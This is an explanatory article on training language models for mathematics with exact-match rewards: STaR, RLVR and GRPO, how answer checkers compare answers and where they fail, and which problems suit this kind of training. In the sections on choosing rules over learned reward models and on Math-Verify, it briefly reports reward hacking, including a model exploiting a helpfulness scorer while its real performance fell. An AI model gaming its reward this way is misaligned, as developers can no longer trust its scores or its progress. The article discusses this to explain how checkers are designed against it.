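# Exact-match rewards in mathematical self-training, and what replaces them when there is no answer key

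## What is an exact-match reward, and how does a model train on it?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from all the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text from web pages and books. For mathematics, they often add a later stage in which the model attempts problems with known answers, a program marks the attempts, and further training shifts the model's probabilities towards the attempts marked correct. The program usually checks only the final answer, returning 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise. This score is the exact-match reward. Training a model on solutions it produced itself is called self-training.

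Exact-match rewards are attractive mostly because they require little human work. A list of problems with their answers is enough, so nobody has to write out worked solutions or read the model's attempts. But each problem must have a single, already known answer that a program can compare with the model's. A lot of mathematics doesn't meet these conditions, including proofs, which have no final answer, and open problems, whose answers are unknown.

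### One problem and its score

Here is a competition problem that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, their report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, print together with a model's solution. Take positive real numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that add up to 17, and let $S_n$ be the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}.$$

For exactly one positive integer $n$, $S_n$ is a whole number. Which $n$?

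Each square root is the length of the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs $2k-1$ and $a_k$. Laid end to end, the hypotenuses form a path that runs 17 units across and climbs $1 + 3 + \dots + (2n-1) = n^2$ units. The shortest such path is a straight line, so $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$. The model suggests this geometric argument, expresses doubt about it, and derives the same formula by calculus. If $S_n$ equals a whole number $m$, then $(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289 = 17^2$. The factors can only be 17 and 17, which would make $n$ zero, or 1 and 289, which give $m = 145$ and $n^2 = 144$, so $n = 12$. The model writes 12 inside a box, using a typesetting command that makes the answer easy for a program to find.

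Write $x$ for the problem, $a^*$ for its reference answer (the known correct answer stored with it) and $y$ for a sampled solution, meaning one complete attempt drawn at random from the model's output distribution. If $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the final answer that the program extracts, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y) = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

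The reference answer is 12, so this solution scores 1. Had the model slipped in the last line and boxed 13, the same page of sound geometry would have scored 0, exactly like a page of nonsense. (The equals sign hides some work, since a program has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number and does not always manage it.)

Because the reward is always 0 or 1, its expected value, the average over many sampled solutions, is the probability $q$ that the model solves the problem. Maximising the expected reward therefore means making the model solve the problem more often. There are two main ways to turn this reward, given only at the end of a long text, into a change in the model's weights.

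### Keep the correct solutions, fine-tune, repeat

The simpler way is to throw out the failures and train on what is left. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, set out the loop for language models:

1. Show the model a handful of worked examples and have it attempt every problem in a training set.
2. Discard each solution whose final answer differs from the reference answer.
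3. Fine-tune on the survivors, that is, train the model to predict those texts token by token.
4. Go back to the first step with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy stops rising.

In the third step, Zelikman and colleagues started each round of fine-tuning from the original model rather than the latest one, to avoid overfitting.

They tested the loop on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using GSM8K, a set of school word problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. With worked examples in the prompt and no further training, GPT-J solved 3.1% of the test problems. Fine-tuning it to state answers directly, without reasoning, raised accuracy to 5.8%. Training it with the loop raised accuracy to 10.1%, although only a quarter of the training problems yielded a correct solution to train on. These scores are low by present standards, but the loop had tripled the model's original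 accuracy, and the only reasoning written by people was in the few prompt examples.

The loop's main limit is that a problem the model never solves contributes nothing to training, so progress ends once the model stops solving new problems. Zelikman and colleagues address this with a method they call rationalization. When the model fails, they show it the correct answer as a hint and let it reason towards that answer. They then delete the hint from the training text, as if the model had solved the problem alone. With rationalization, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, but the gain on GSM8K was only about half a percentage point.

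Why should fine-tuning on the survivors raise the expected reward at all? The gradient of $q$, the direction in which to move the weights so that $q$ rises fastest, is

$$\nabla q = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) \,\right],$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to solution $y$. The reward sits inside as a multiplier. For a wrong solution it is 0 and the term disappears, which is the filtering step. For a correct one it is 1, and what is left is an instruction to make this text more probable, which is what fine-tuning does. STaR therefore approximates a standard reinforcement-learning update. The approximation is rough: the method takes the model's single most likely solution in place of random samples, and it takes many training steps on the same batch.

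Zelikman and colleagues credit the idea to expert iteration, which Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced in 2017, before language models could do arithmetic. In expert iteration, a fast "apprentice" imitates a slower, stronger "expert", the improved apprentice becomes part of the next expert, and the cycle repeats. STaR uses the answer key as the expert, so the expert stays the same throughout training.

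Later versions mostly dropped the hints and drew several solutions per problem, according to a short survey in *AdaSTaR* (2025). They differed on whether each round should restart from the base model or continue from the previous round's model. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) groups work by Yuan and colleagues (2023) and Singh and colleagues (2024) with these methods, since all of them rely on sampling solutions and verifying them. Practitioners often use "rejection sampling" for a single round, in which they draw many solutions, reject the wrong ones, and train the model on the rest. "Expert iteration" tends to mean that the rounds repeat, though people use the terms loosely.

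Researchers kept using the technique after reinforcement learning arrived. To build DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues sampled several solutions per problem from a partly trained model, kept only the correct ones, and collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for fine-tuning, well over half of them in mathematics.

### Comparing solutions to the same problem

Filtering wastes information in two ways. The model learns nothing from wrong solutions, and a correct solution to a problem it nearly always solves counts as much as a rare success on a hard one. Reinforcement learning, as usually practiced now, addresses both by comparing each solution's reward with the reward expected on that problem.

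This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) in *Tülu 3*, an openly documented family of models. They took the usual method for training on human preferences and replaced the neural network that predicts those preferences with a checking function. The function returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a scale chosen for convenience. They describe RLVR as a simplified relative of STaR, and others had already trained on answer matching for mathematics alone. *Tülu 3* extended this work by making RLVR one stage in building a general-purpose model and by checking instruction-following as well as mathematics.

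Lambert and colleagues judged what counts as better than expected with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward. The value model is typically about as large as the model being trained. Predicting the reward is hard because the value model must estimate from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct, and a long solution may later reverse its earlier steps.

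Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek published in 2024, does away with the value model. It samples a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem and lets the group's average serve as the expectation. The group-relative advantage of solution $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model attempts the path problem eight times and two attempts end in 12. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If seven of eight attempts are correct after more training, each correct attempt gets only about +0.38 and the wrong one gets about −2.65.

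| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

If a share $q$ of the group is correct, each correct solution gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each incorrect one gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. The rarer outcome gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so GRPO moves probability from the worse solutions to the better ones and doesn't score any solution independently of its group.

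In each training step, the current model samples a group of solutions for each problem in a batch. A program scores every solution, and the formula converts the scores into advantages. The update then raises the probability of every token in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it in solutions with a negative advantage. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so a wrong turn that the model later corrects gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. The updates can favor useful steps over wrong turns only across many samples, as useful steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones.

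Two brakes keep the step small. GRPO tracks the ratio $\rho_i$ between a solution's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that sampled it, and it maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\bigr) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, a correct solution brings no further gain once the update has made it 1.2 times as probable as before. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. Some teams set $\beta$ to zero.

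DeepSeek also compared the two algorithms on a smaller model and a standard set of competition problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at PPO's usual setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning of one parameter. The reasons to prefer GRPO are therefore mainly that it uses less memory and is more convenient. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, so when two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets +0.75 and each incorrect one gets −0.25.

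*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests how much wrong solutions contribute to training. Its method still compares each solution with the rest of its group, but sets every negative advantage to zero. In the simplest version, without dividing by the standard deviation, the remaining update points in the direction of $\nabla q$, as in STaR, but is multiplied by $1 - q$. A problem the model solves a quarter of the time gets weight 0.75, and one it solves seven times in eight gets 0.125. On three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, the method matched or beat ordinary GRPO. This is some evidence that correct solutions provide enough signal by themselves if easy problems count for less, but the result may not hold for models a hundred times larger.

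### Groups with nothing to compare

In the top and bottom rows of the table, all eight solutions are wrong or all eight are right, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The problem then contributes nothing to the update, even though the computers spent time generating the solutions and the program marked them accurately. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

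In GRPO, a group of $G$ sampled answers gives no training signal if all are correct or all are wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $q$, this happens with probability $q^G + (1-q)^G$. At $q = 0.5$ and $G = 8$, that is under 1%. At $q = 0.05$ it is 66%, and doubling the group to 16 only lowers it to 44%. The model therefore mostly gets no signal from hard problems, where it has the most to learn. STaR also got no signal from problems the model never solved, but it would have kept training on solutions to easy problems after the model no longer needed them. GRPO gets no signal from problems the model always solves.

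He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured the waste on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In 28% to 45% of groups, every answer received the same reward, even though the training problems were of middling difficulty. Across 245 training configurations, the share of these uniform groups early in training accounted for about 62% of the variation in final accuracy. That figure may overstate their effect, because the configurations also differed in model size and problem difficulty, and a small model on hard problems will both produce uniform groups and end with low accuracy.

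The usual remedy is to leave such groups out. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, filters out every group whose solutions all receive the same reward, according to Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of RLVR, *Checking the Checkers*. Filtering does not help the model learn from those problems, but it keeps groups with no training signal from diluting the batch.

He and colleagues instead train on the uniform groups by adding a few invented rewards to the list before computing the mean and standard deviation. The answers in an all-wrong group then score slightly below the mean, so training makes them less likely. Those in an all-correct group score above it and become more likely. This cut the share of groups that produce no update by roughly 60% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points over plain GRPO. They acknowledge that the artificial comparison biases the update, but argue that a biased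 update is better than none.

### Why rules, and how far they went

The gains from RLVR in *Tülu 3* were modest. For the 8-billion-parameter model, RLVR raised accuracy on GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6% and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, from 42.0% to 43.7%. The 70-billion-parameter model gained less than a point on MATH and nothing on GSM8K, where it already stood at 93.5%. RLVR was the final stage for these models, after a good deal of other training.

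Two months later, Guo and colleagues used the exact-match reward without first fine-tuning the model on human solutions. They started DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model of 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text, and trained it with GRPO for 10,400 steps, with 16 solutions per problem. The mathematics part of the data contained 26,000 problems whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations. The model earned a second reward of equal weight for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, but neither reward depended on how it reasoned.

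Guo and colleagues tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. During training, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its solutions also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. They estimate that the computing for this run cost about $202,000, not counting the base model.

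For reasoning tasks, they chose not to use a learned reward model, which is a neural network trained to score outputs. Their main concern was reward hacking, in which a model, given enough training, finds outputs that score well because of a flaw in the scorer rather than because they are better. They had seen this happen when training against a network that scored helpfulness. The scores kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell. A short program that compares two answers gives a model far less to exploit. They also wanted to avoid retraining the reward model as the main model changed, which would take computing time and complicate the pipeline.

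Lambert and colleagues had come to a similar view after trying to add a reward model's score to the exact-match reward. The combination did worse on GSM8K than the exact-match reward alone and gave noisier results elsewhere. Neither team gave up reward models entirely. DeepSeek used them to train the finished R1, though not R1-Zero, on general requests such as writing, where no rule was available, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

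By late 2026, the strongest models saturate AIME and other contests graded only on the final answer, so these contests no longer separate the best models from one another. Training on exact-match rewards has improved final-answer accuracy about as far as such contests can measure, though how much the gains reflect better reasoning is disputed.

### Counting successes, and what counts as self-training

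Accuracy needs a definition when the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. With $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, the estimate for one problem is the chance that a random choice of $k$ of them includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

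For the path problem with two correct solutions out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$, and pass@8 is 1. Pass@1 is the average accuracy. The AIME figures above are pass@1 scores, and the final evaluations used 64 samples per problem to reduce random variation. A high pass@k at large $k$ means only that a correct solution appears among the samples, and someone without the answer key may not be able to identify it.

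If pass@8 on the training problems is 0.7, about 30% of groups of eight solutions will contain no correct one, and the model can't learn anything from those groups through either filtering or GRPO.

Both kinds of loop count as self-training because the model learns from text it wrote itself, and people supply only the problems and the answers. Training one model on another's solutions is called distillation and does not count as self-training, even if an answer key filters the solutions first. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples from the R1 project. STaR's hinted solutions are a borderline case, because the model wrote them itself but had already seen the answer.

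## How does a program decide that two answers are the same?

An answer checker, the rule-based program that computes the exact-match reward, has only two pieces of text to compare, and the same number can be written in many ways. One half can appear as 1/2, 0.5, 50%, or `\frac{1}{2}` in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write formulas. The checker has to allow for these differences. Scoring a correct answer 0 is a false negative, and scoring an incorrect answer 1 is a false positive.

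### From boxed text to a verdict

Suppose a problem asks for a probability, and the answer in the key is 1/3. The model counts 12 favorable cases out of 36 and ends its solution with `\boxed{\dfrac{12}{36}}`.

The checker first has to find the answer in a response that may be thousands of words long. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used open-source checker, tries a list of text patterns in order, starting with the most specific ways of announcing an answer. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last match first.

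Next, the checker cleans up the answers. `\dfrac` prints a larger fraction than `\frac` but means the same thing, so the checker rewrites both in the same form. It also removes spaces, units and prefixes such as "x =". The checker for *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of university competition problems, also deletes the commas in large numbers and words such as "degrees" and "dollars". Removing units lets "10 cm" match a reference answer of 10, but a checker that removes every unit also treats 10 cm and 10 m as the same answer.

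The program now has 12/36 and 1/3. They don't match in a string comparison, which checks them character by character. A numeric comparison converts both to 0.3333..., so they match and the answer scores 1. Numeric comparison needs a tolerance, a small difference that the program ignores, because computers round most fractions and models often do too. Without a tolerance, 0.333333 wouldn't match 1/3.

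For answers that contain variables, checkers use a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas by rule. The usual choice is SymPy, an open-source system for Python. If the reference answer is $(x+1)^2$ and the model writes $x^2+2x+1$, the checker subtracts one from the other and uses SymPy to simplify the difference. If the result is 0, the two answers are equal.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | What makes them match |
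|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | `\dfrac{1}{3}` | Clean-up, then string comparison |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Numeric comparison |
| 1/3 | 12/36 | Numeric comparison |
| 1/3 | 0.333333 | Numeric comparison with a tolerance |
| $(x+1)^2$ | $x^2+2x+1$ | Symbolic comparison |
| 1, 3 | 3, 1 | Comparison as sets |
| 18.8° | 18.8 | Removal of the unit |

When an answer is a list, the checker has to infer from the brackets and commas whether order matters. The solutions of an equation have no order, so "1, 3" and "3, 1" are the same answer, but the points (1, 3) and (3, 1) are different.

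With Math-Verify, the result can depend on which answer is the reference. The program accepts the interval (1, 2) if the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality if the reference is the interval. Hugging Face built in this asymmetry to prevent reward hacking. Suppose the problem is to solve $x^2 - 3x + 2 < 0$ and the reference is (1, 2). The inequality in the question describes the same set of numbers as the interval, so a checker that compared only the sets would reward a model for copying out the question. However, a model that solves the problem and writes 1 < x < 2 also scores 0, unless the developer changes a setting.

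Some rewards also depend on the form of a correct answer. For GSM8K, *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) gives 2 points to an answer that matches the reference string exactly and 1.5 to one that matches only in value. If three of four solutions score 2 and the fourth scores 1.5, the mean is 1.875. Ordinary GRPO then gives the fourth solution a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely even though its answer is correct.

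### Why no checker can be complete

No algebra system can settle every comparison, even with unlimited time. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no program can always decide correctly whether a formula equals zero for every $x$, if the formula can be any built from rational numbers, π, the natural logarithm of 2 and the variable $x$, using addition, multiplication, sine, the exponential function, absolute value and the substitution of one formula into another. Two formulas are equal exactly when their difference is zero everywhere, so the same limit applies to deciding whether they are equal.

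The proof encodes questions about whole numbers in formulas about real numbers. Because $\sin^2(\pi x)$ is zero exactly when $x$ is a whole number, one can use terms like it to turn an equation in whole numbers into a formula $u(x)$ that is negative somewhere exactly when the equation has a solution. The expression $|u| - u$ is positive where $u$ is negative and zero elsewhere, so it is zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no solution. A program that could always recognize when a formula is zero everywhere could therefore tell which of these equations have solutions. Mathematicians had already proved that no program can do this for all equations built from addition, multiplication and powers.

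The theorem doesn't rule out reliable programs for simpler kinds of answer. A program can compare two fractions exactly by cross-multiplying, and two polynomials by expanding them and comparing coefficients. For harder formulas, checkers try to simplify the difference between the two, and give up if this takes more than a few seconds. According to SymPy's documentation, this method is not infallible but works well on most common expressions. SymPy can also evaluate both formulas at random points, which is how it confirms that $\cos^2 x - \sin^2 x$ equals $\cos 2x$. A clear difference at one point proves that the formulas are unequal, while agreement at several points only makes it very likely that they are equal.

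A checker has to return a score even when it can't tell whether two answers match. The one in *Putnam-AXIOM* treats every parsing error and timeout as a mismatch. This keeps garbled output from earning a reward, but also marks some correct answers wrong.

### Trouble with periods and spaces

In practice, a stray period causes far more trouble than undecidable equality. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often checkers reject answers that are certainly correct. Grading real model outputs would have required a trusted judge, so Xin started from reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a final period. Any rejection of such a rewrite is a false negative by construction. Other rewrites deliberately changed the meaning, to catch false positives. The audit used 43 kinds of rewrite on 4,990 answers, 2,000 of them invented to cover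 rare forms such as sets and intervals. Four checker configurations returned these results, out of 307,420 verdicts in all:

| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got any verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String clean-up program from DeepSeek's mathematics models | 95.2% | 100% |
| String, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
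| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The string program, which does no algebra, scored highest, partly because Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is meant to handle. It rejected all 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3, but these didn't count against it. Math-Verify accepted all of them when reading LaTeX. The three-step checker should have handled them easily, but it failed to parse any. It accepted every equivalent rewrite that it could parse, so its only errors on equivalent rewrites were crashes or similar failures.

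Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures when Math-Verify read LaTeX and 74.1% when it read plain expressions. Both configurations rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a period or a line break followed it. These shares depend on the mix of rewrites. About half of the rewrites counted for the LaTeX configuration changed only whitespace or punctuation. It rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but the test included far fewer sets. Xin also notes that real models don't produce the variants at these rates, so a developer can't use the table to estimate what share of correct answers a training run would lose. The table does suggest that a few lines of extra clean-up code could remove many of the errors.

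### When the tolerance is too generous

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but Xin found one systematic case. The three-step checker ignores differences of up to one part in 10,000. For a model's answer $a$ and a reference answer $b$, it accepts if

$$|a - b| \le 0.0001 \times |b|.$$

For a reference answer of 1,000, the permitted difference is 0.1, so the checker rejects 1,001. For 10,000, the permitted difference is 1, so the checker accepts 10,001. For 1,000,000, it is 100, so any of 201 whole numbers would earn the full reward.

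The audit matched this arithmetic. The three-step checker accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The other three configurations rejected off-by-one answers at every size. Across the whole test, the three-step checker accepted 16% of off-by-one answers, but that average mainly reflects how many large numbers the test contained.

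Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, a model for Indian entrance examinations in science and mathematics, used a much looser rule as a training reward:

$$|a - b| \le \max\bigl(0.01 \times \max(|a|, |b|),\ 0.01\bigr).$$

Under this formula, 101 matches 100 because the difference of 1 is below the permitted 1.01. Off-by-one answers pass whenever the larger number is at least 100. The fixed minimum of 0.01 also lets very different small numbers match, such as probabilities of 0.002 and 0.011. The checker compares the answers as strings, then as numbers, then symbolically, and stops at the first match, so the symbolic comparison can't overturn a numeric match.

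A tolerance of 1% makes sense for physics and chemistry, where students round constants and intermediate results. In a counting problem, an answer that is off by one is wrong, but a 1% tolerance would accept it if the correct count is large enough. A checker could avoid most of these errors by requiring exact equality when the reference answer is a whole number and allowing a tolerance only for decimals.

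### Correct answers among the rejected ones

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked for false negatives in real model output. They had a 7-billion-parameter model make four attempts at each problem in Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 problems, and graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker. It rejected about 226,000 boxed answers. Two other language models then compared each rejected answer with the reference answer, and the team counted it as correct only if both models marked it correct. By this test, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. The team checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

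The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, and the checker rejected a much smaller share of the correct answers. Four attempts at each of 250,000 problems make about a million answers, so if Prime Verifier accepted nearly all the others, it rejected roughly one correct answer in ten. That fits the range in Gupta and Joshi's survey, where rule-based checkers recognize 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct.

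The most common cause in this study was ordinary language, which Xin's rewrites mostly did not test. For example, one reference answer was "Any odd number of participants", and the model's was "odd". Formatting was the second most common cause, and differences in notation were third. In a problem about two people sharing a job, the reference answer was 6.46 days and the model gave 84/13, which is more precise. In another, the reference answer was "$2^{-2/3}$, 8" and the model wrote "8, $1/\sqrt[3]{4}$", so a checker would have had to ignore the order and recognize two forms of the same number.

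Some cases are less clear. Xu and colleagues count k < −5 as correct where the reference answer is the interval (−∞, −5), a kind of match that Math-Verify rejects by design. They also accept 1.3% for 1.27%, which a strict examiner might mark wrong. The 38.5% figure therefore depends partly on how lenient one thinks a grader should be.

Asking two large models about every rejected answer would be too expensive during training, so the team fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the job. They trained it on 159,000 labeled examples, half of them correct answers. It reads the problem, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns "True" or "False". It runs only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, which keeps the extra training time to about 6%. This arrangement can turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse, so it can't remove false positives and may add some. (Other systems hand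 the whole decision to a judge model.)

The team then used GRPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, with and without the second check, on 5,000 problems where Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers.

| Model and reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and small model | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
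| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and small model | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems the team chose because their answers are hard to check by rule. On the other three tests, the average gain was only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Those tests may understate the benefit, because the team scored them with Prime Verifier itself, which would miss correct answers written in forms it can't read. Still, there is little evidence that the models got better at mathematics in general, and the training problems were ones on which the second check had the most to correct.

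### Why a benchmark score depends on the checker

Benchmarks use the same kind of program to score finished models, so the same answers can get different scores from different checkers. The largest demonstration is Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025). The company's public ranking of open models used 1,324 of the hardest problems from MATH. The original checker looked for the exact wording "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A model that gave its answer in any other form scored 0, even if the answer was correct. The checker also failed to read "100%" or to match 1/3 with 0.333333.

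Hugging Face replaced its old answer checker with Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 models. On average, models gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores more than doubled for Alibaba's Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek's, which usually wrote their answers inside `\boxed{}`, a notation the old checker couldn't read. Many models rose 200 or more places in the ranking.

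A checker's errors don't lower every score by the same proportion. Suppose two models each solve 80% of the problems. If the checker marks a tenth of one model's correct answers wrong and half of the other's, they score 72% and 40%, and the whole gap comes from how the models write their answers. A benchmark designer may want to test whether a model follows formatting instructions, but a single score mixes that with mathematical ability.

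Answer extraction, the step before comparison, can alone shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. When Xin passed answers to the checkers with the box still around them, Math-Verify accepted 75.1% of them when reading LaTeX and 8.0% when reading plain expressions. The string program accepted none because it relies on other code to remove the box first, so a perfect model would score zero if a tester forgot that step.

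Some teams now run more than one checker. *When2Think* (2026) combines Math-Verify with MARIO Eval, a program that applies different rules to different types of answer. A second program can recognize forms that the first one misses, but accepting an answer whenever either program does would also let through the false positives of both. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares several checkers on the same pairs of answers. A strict script failed on boxes and punctuation, while Math-Verify handled those but had trouble with separate ranges and multiple tuples.

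The right configuration also depends on the purpose. For rewards, Hugging Face recommends turning off Math-Verify's repair of malformed LaTeX, so that the model learns to write valid formulas. An answer with malformed LaTeX can then receive no reward in training but count as correct on a benchmark, even though the same library checks both. In Xin's audit, the two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of equivalent pairs. Xin recommends that papers state the checker's name, version and extraction settings, and the version of its parsing software, but finds that they almost never give the configuration.

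## Which mathematical problems can be scored this way?

Even with a perfect answer checker, a problem needs a reference answer that the model can't reach too easily. Many problems have no reference answer, or have one that is too easy to reach, so people who build training sets for RLVR often discard most of what they collect.

### Five conditions

For *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) chose problems for reinforcement learning that have a single correct answer with a short closed form, such as a number or a formula. The questions also had to be open-ended, so that a model couldn't easily guess the answer. For training, the reference answer should be right, and the model should solve the problem some of the time but not always. Albalak and colleagues mostly leave the choice of difficulty to whoever trains on the set.

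| Condition | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Find the smallest prime above 100. | Find a prime above 100. |
| Short closed form | How many divisors does 360 have? | Which whole numbers are sums of two squares? |
| Hard to guess | Find the last three digits of $7^{2026}$. | Is $2^{61}-1$ prime? |
| Trustworthy reference | A contest problem with the jury's official answer | A forum problem whose posters disagree about the answer |
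| Suitable difficulty | The 17-unit path problem, for a model that solves it twice in eight attempts | The same problem, for a model that always or never solves it |

The last condition depends on the model as well as the problem. Albalak and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. It solved 36.5% of the problems less than a fifth of the time and 28.6% more than four fifths of the time. It solved almost nothing from two of the competition collections, so training this model on them with GRPO would provide practically no signal. Those problems would be useful for training a stronger model, but many of the others would be too easy.

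If no sampled solution agrees with the reference answer, the problem may be very hard, or the reference may be wrong. For most of their sources, Albalak and colleagues kept a problem only if the small model or a much larger one reached the reference answer at least once. This filter removes many wrong references, but also correct ones for problems that neither model could solve. A wrong reference can still pass the filter if it matches a common mistake.

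Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a reasoning model, describes a way to keep more of the hard problems. When the strongest of several solver models rarely reaches the reference answer, a judge model compares the reference with that solver's most common answer, with the two shown in random order. The team drops the problem if the judge prefers the solver's answer and keeps it as a hard one if the judge prefers the reference. The judge can also be wrong. *RIMO* (2025), an olympiad benchmark, relies on people instead. It generally includes a contest problem without an official key only if at least two of three independent community sources give the same answer.

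### What a lucky guess does

If a blind guess is right with probability $g$, the chance that at least one of $G$ sampled solutions is right by luck is

$$1 - (1-g)^G.$$

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a variant of GRPO, samples 16 solutions per problem and leaves out any group whose solutions all receive the same reward. The probability that at least one of 16 random guesses is correct is $1 - 0.75^{16} \approx 0.99$ on a four-option question and $1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 0.016$ when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as on AIME.

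If the model can't solve the four-option question and guesses, on average four of its 16 solutions will still end in the right letter. When four do, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other twelve −0.58, just as it would if the model had correctly solved the problem a quarter of the time. The update therefore makes the right letter more probable, along with the false algebra before it.

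Some of the error from rewarding lucky guesses cancels out over many problems, because the bad reasoning before a lucky guess is no better on average than the bad reasoning before an unlucky one. But guessing also shrinks the difference in reward between good and bad methods, and that doesn't cancel. If a careful derivation gives the right answer 40% of the time and a quick guess among four options gives it 25% of the time, the derivation earns only 0.15 more reward on average. With a thousand possible answers, the guess earns 0.001 and the difference grows to 0.399, so the updates favor the derivation much more strongly.

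Lucky guesses can also get a problem through a difficulty filter. *DeepVision-103K* (2026), a set of mathematics problems with images, keeps problems that a model solves between one eighth and seven eighths of the time. A model that can't solve a four-option question but guesses at random eight times has about a 90% chance of scoring in that range.

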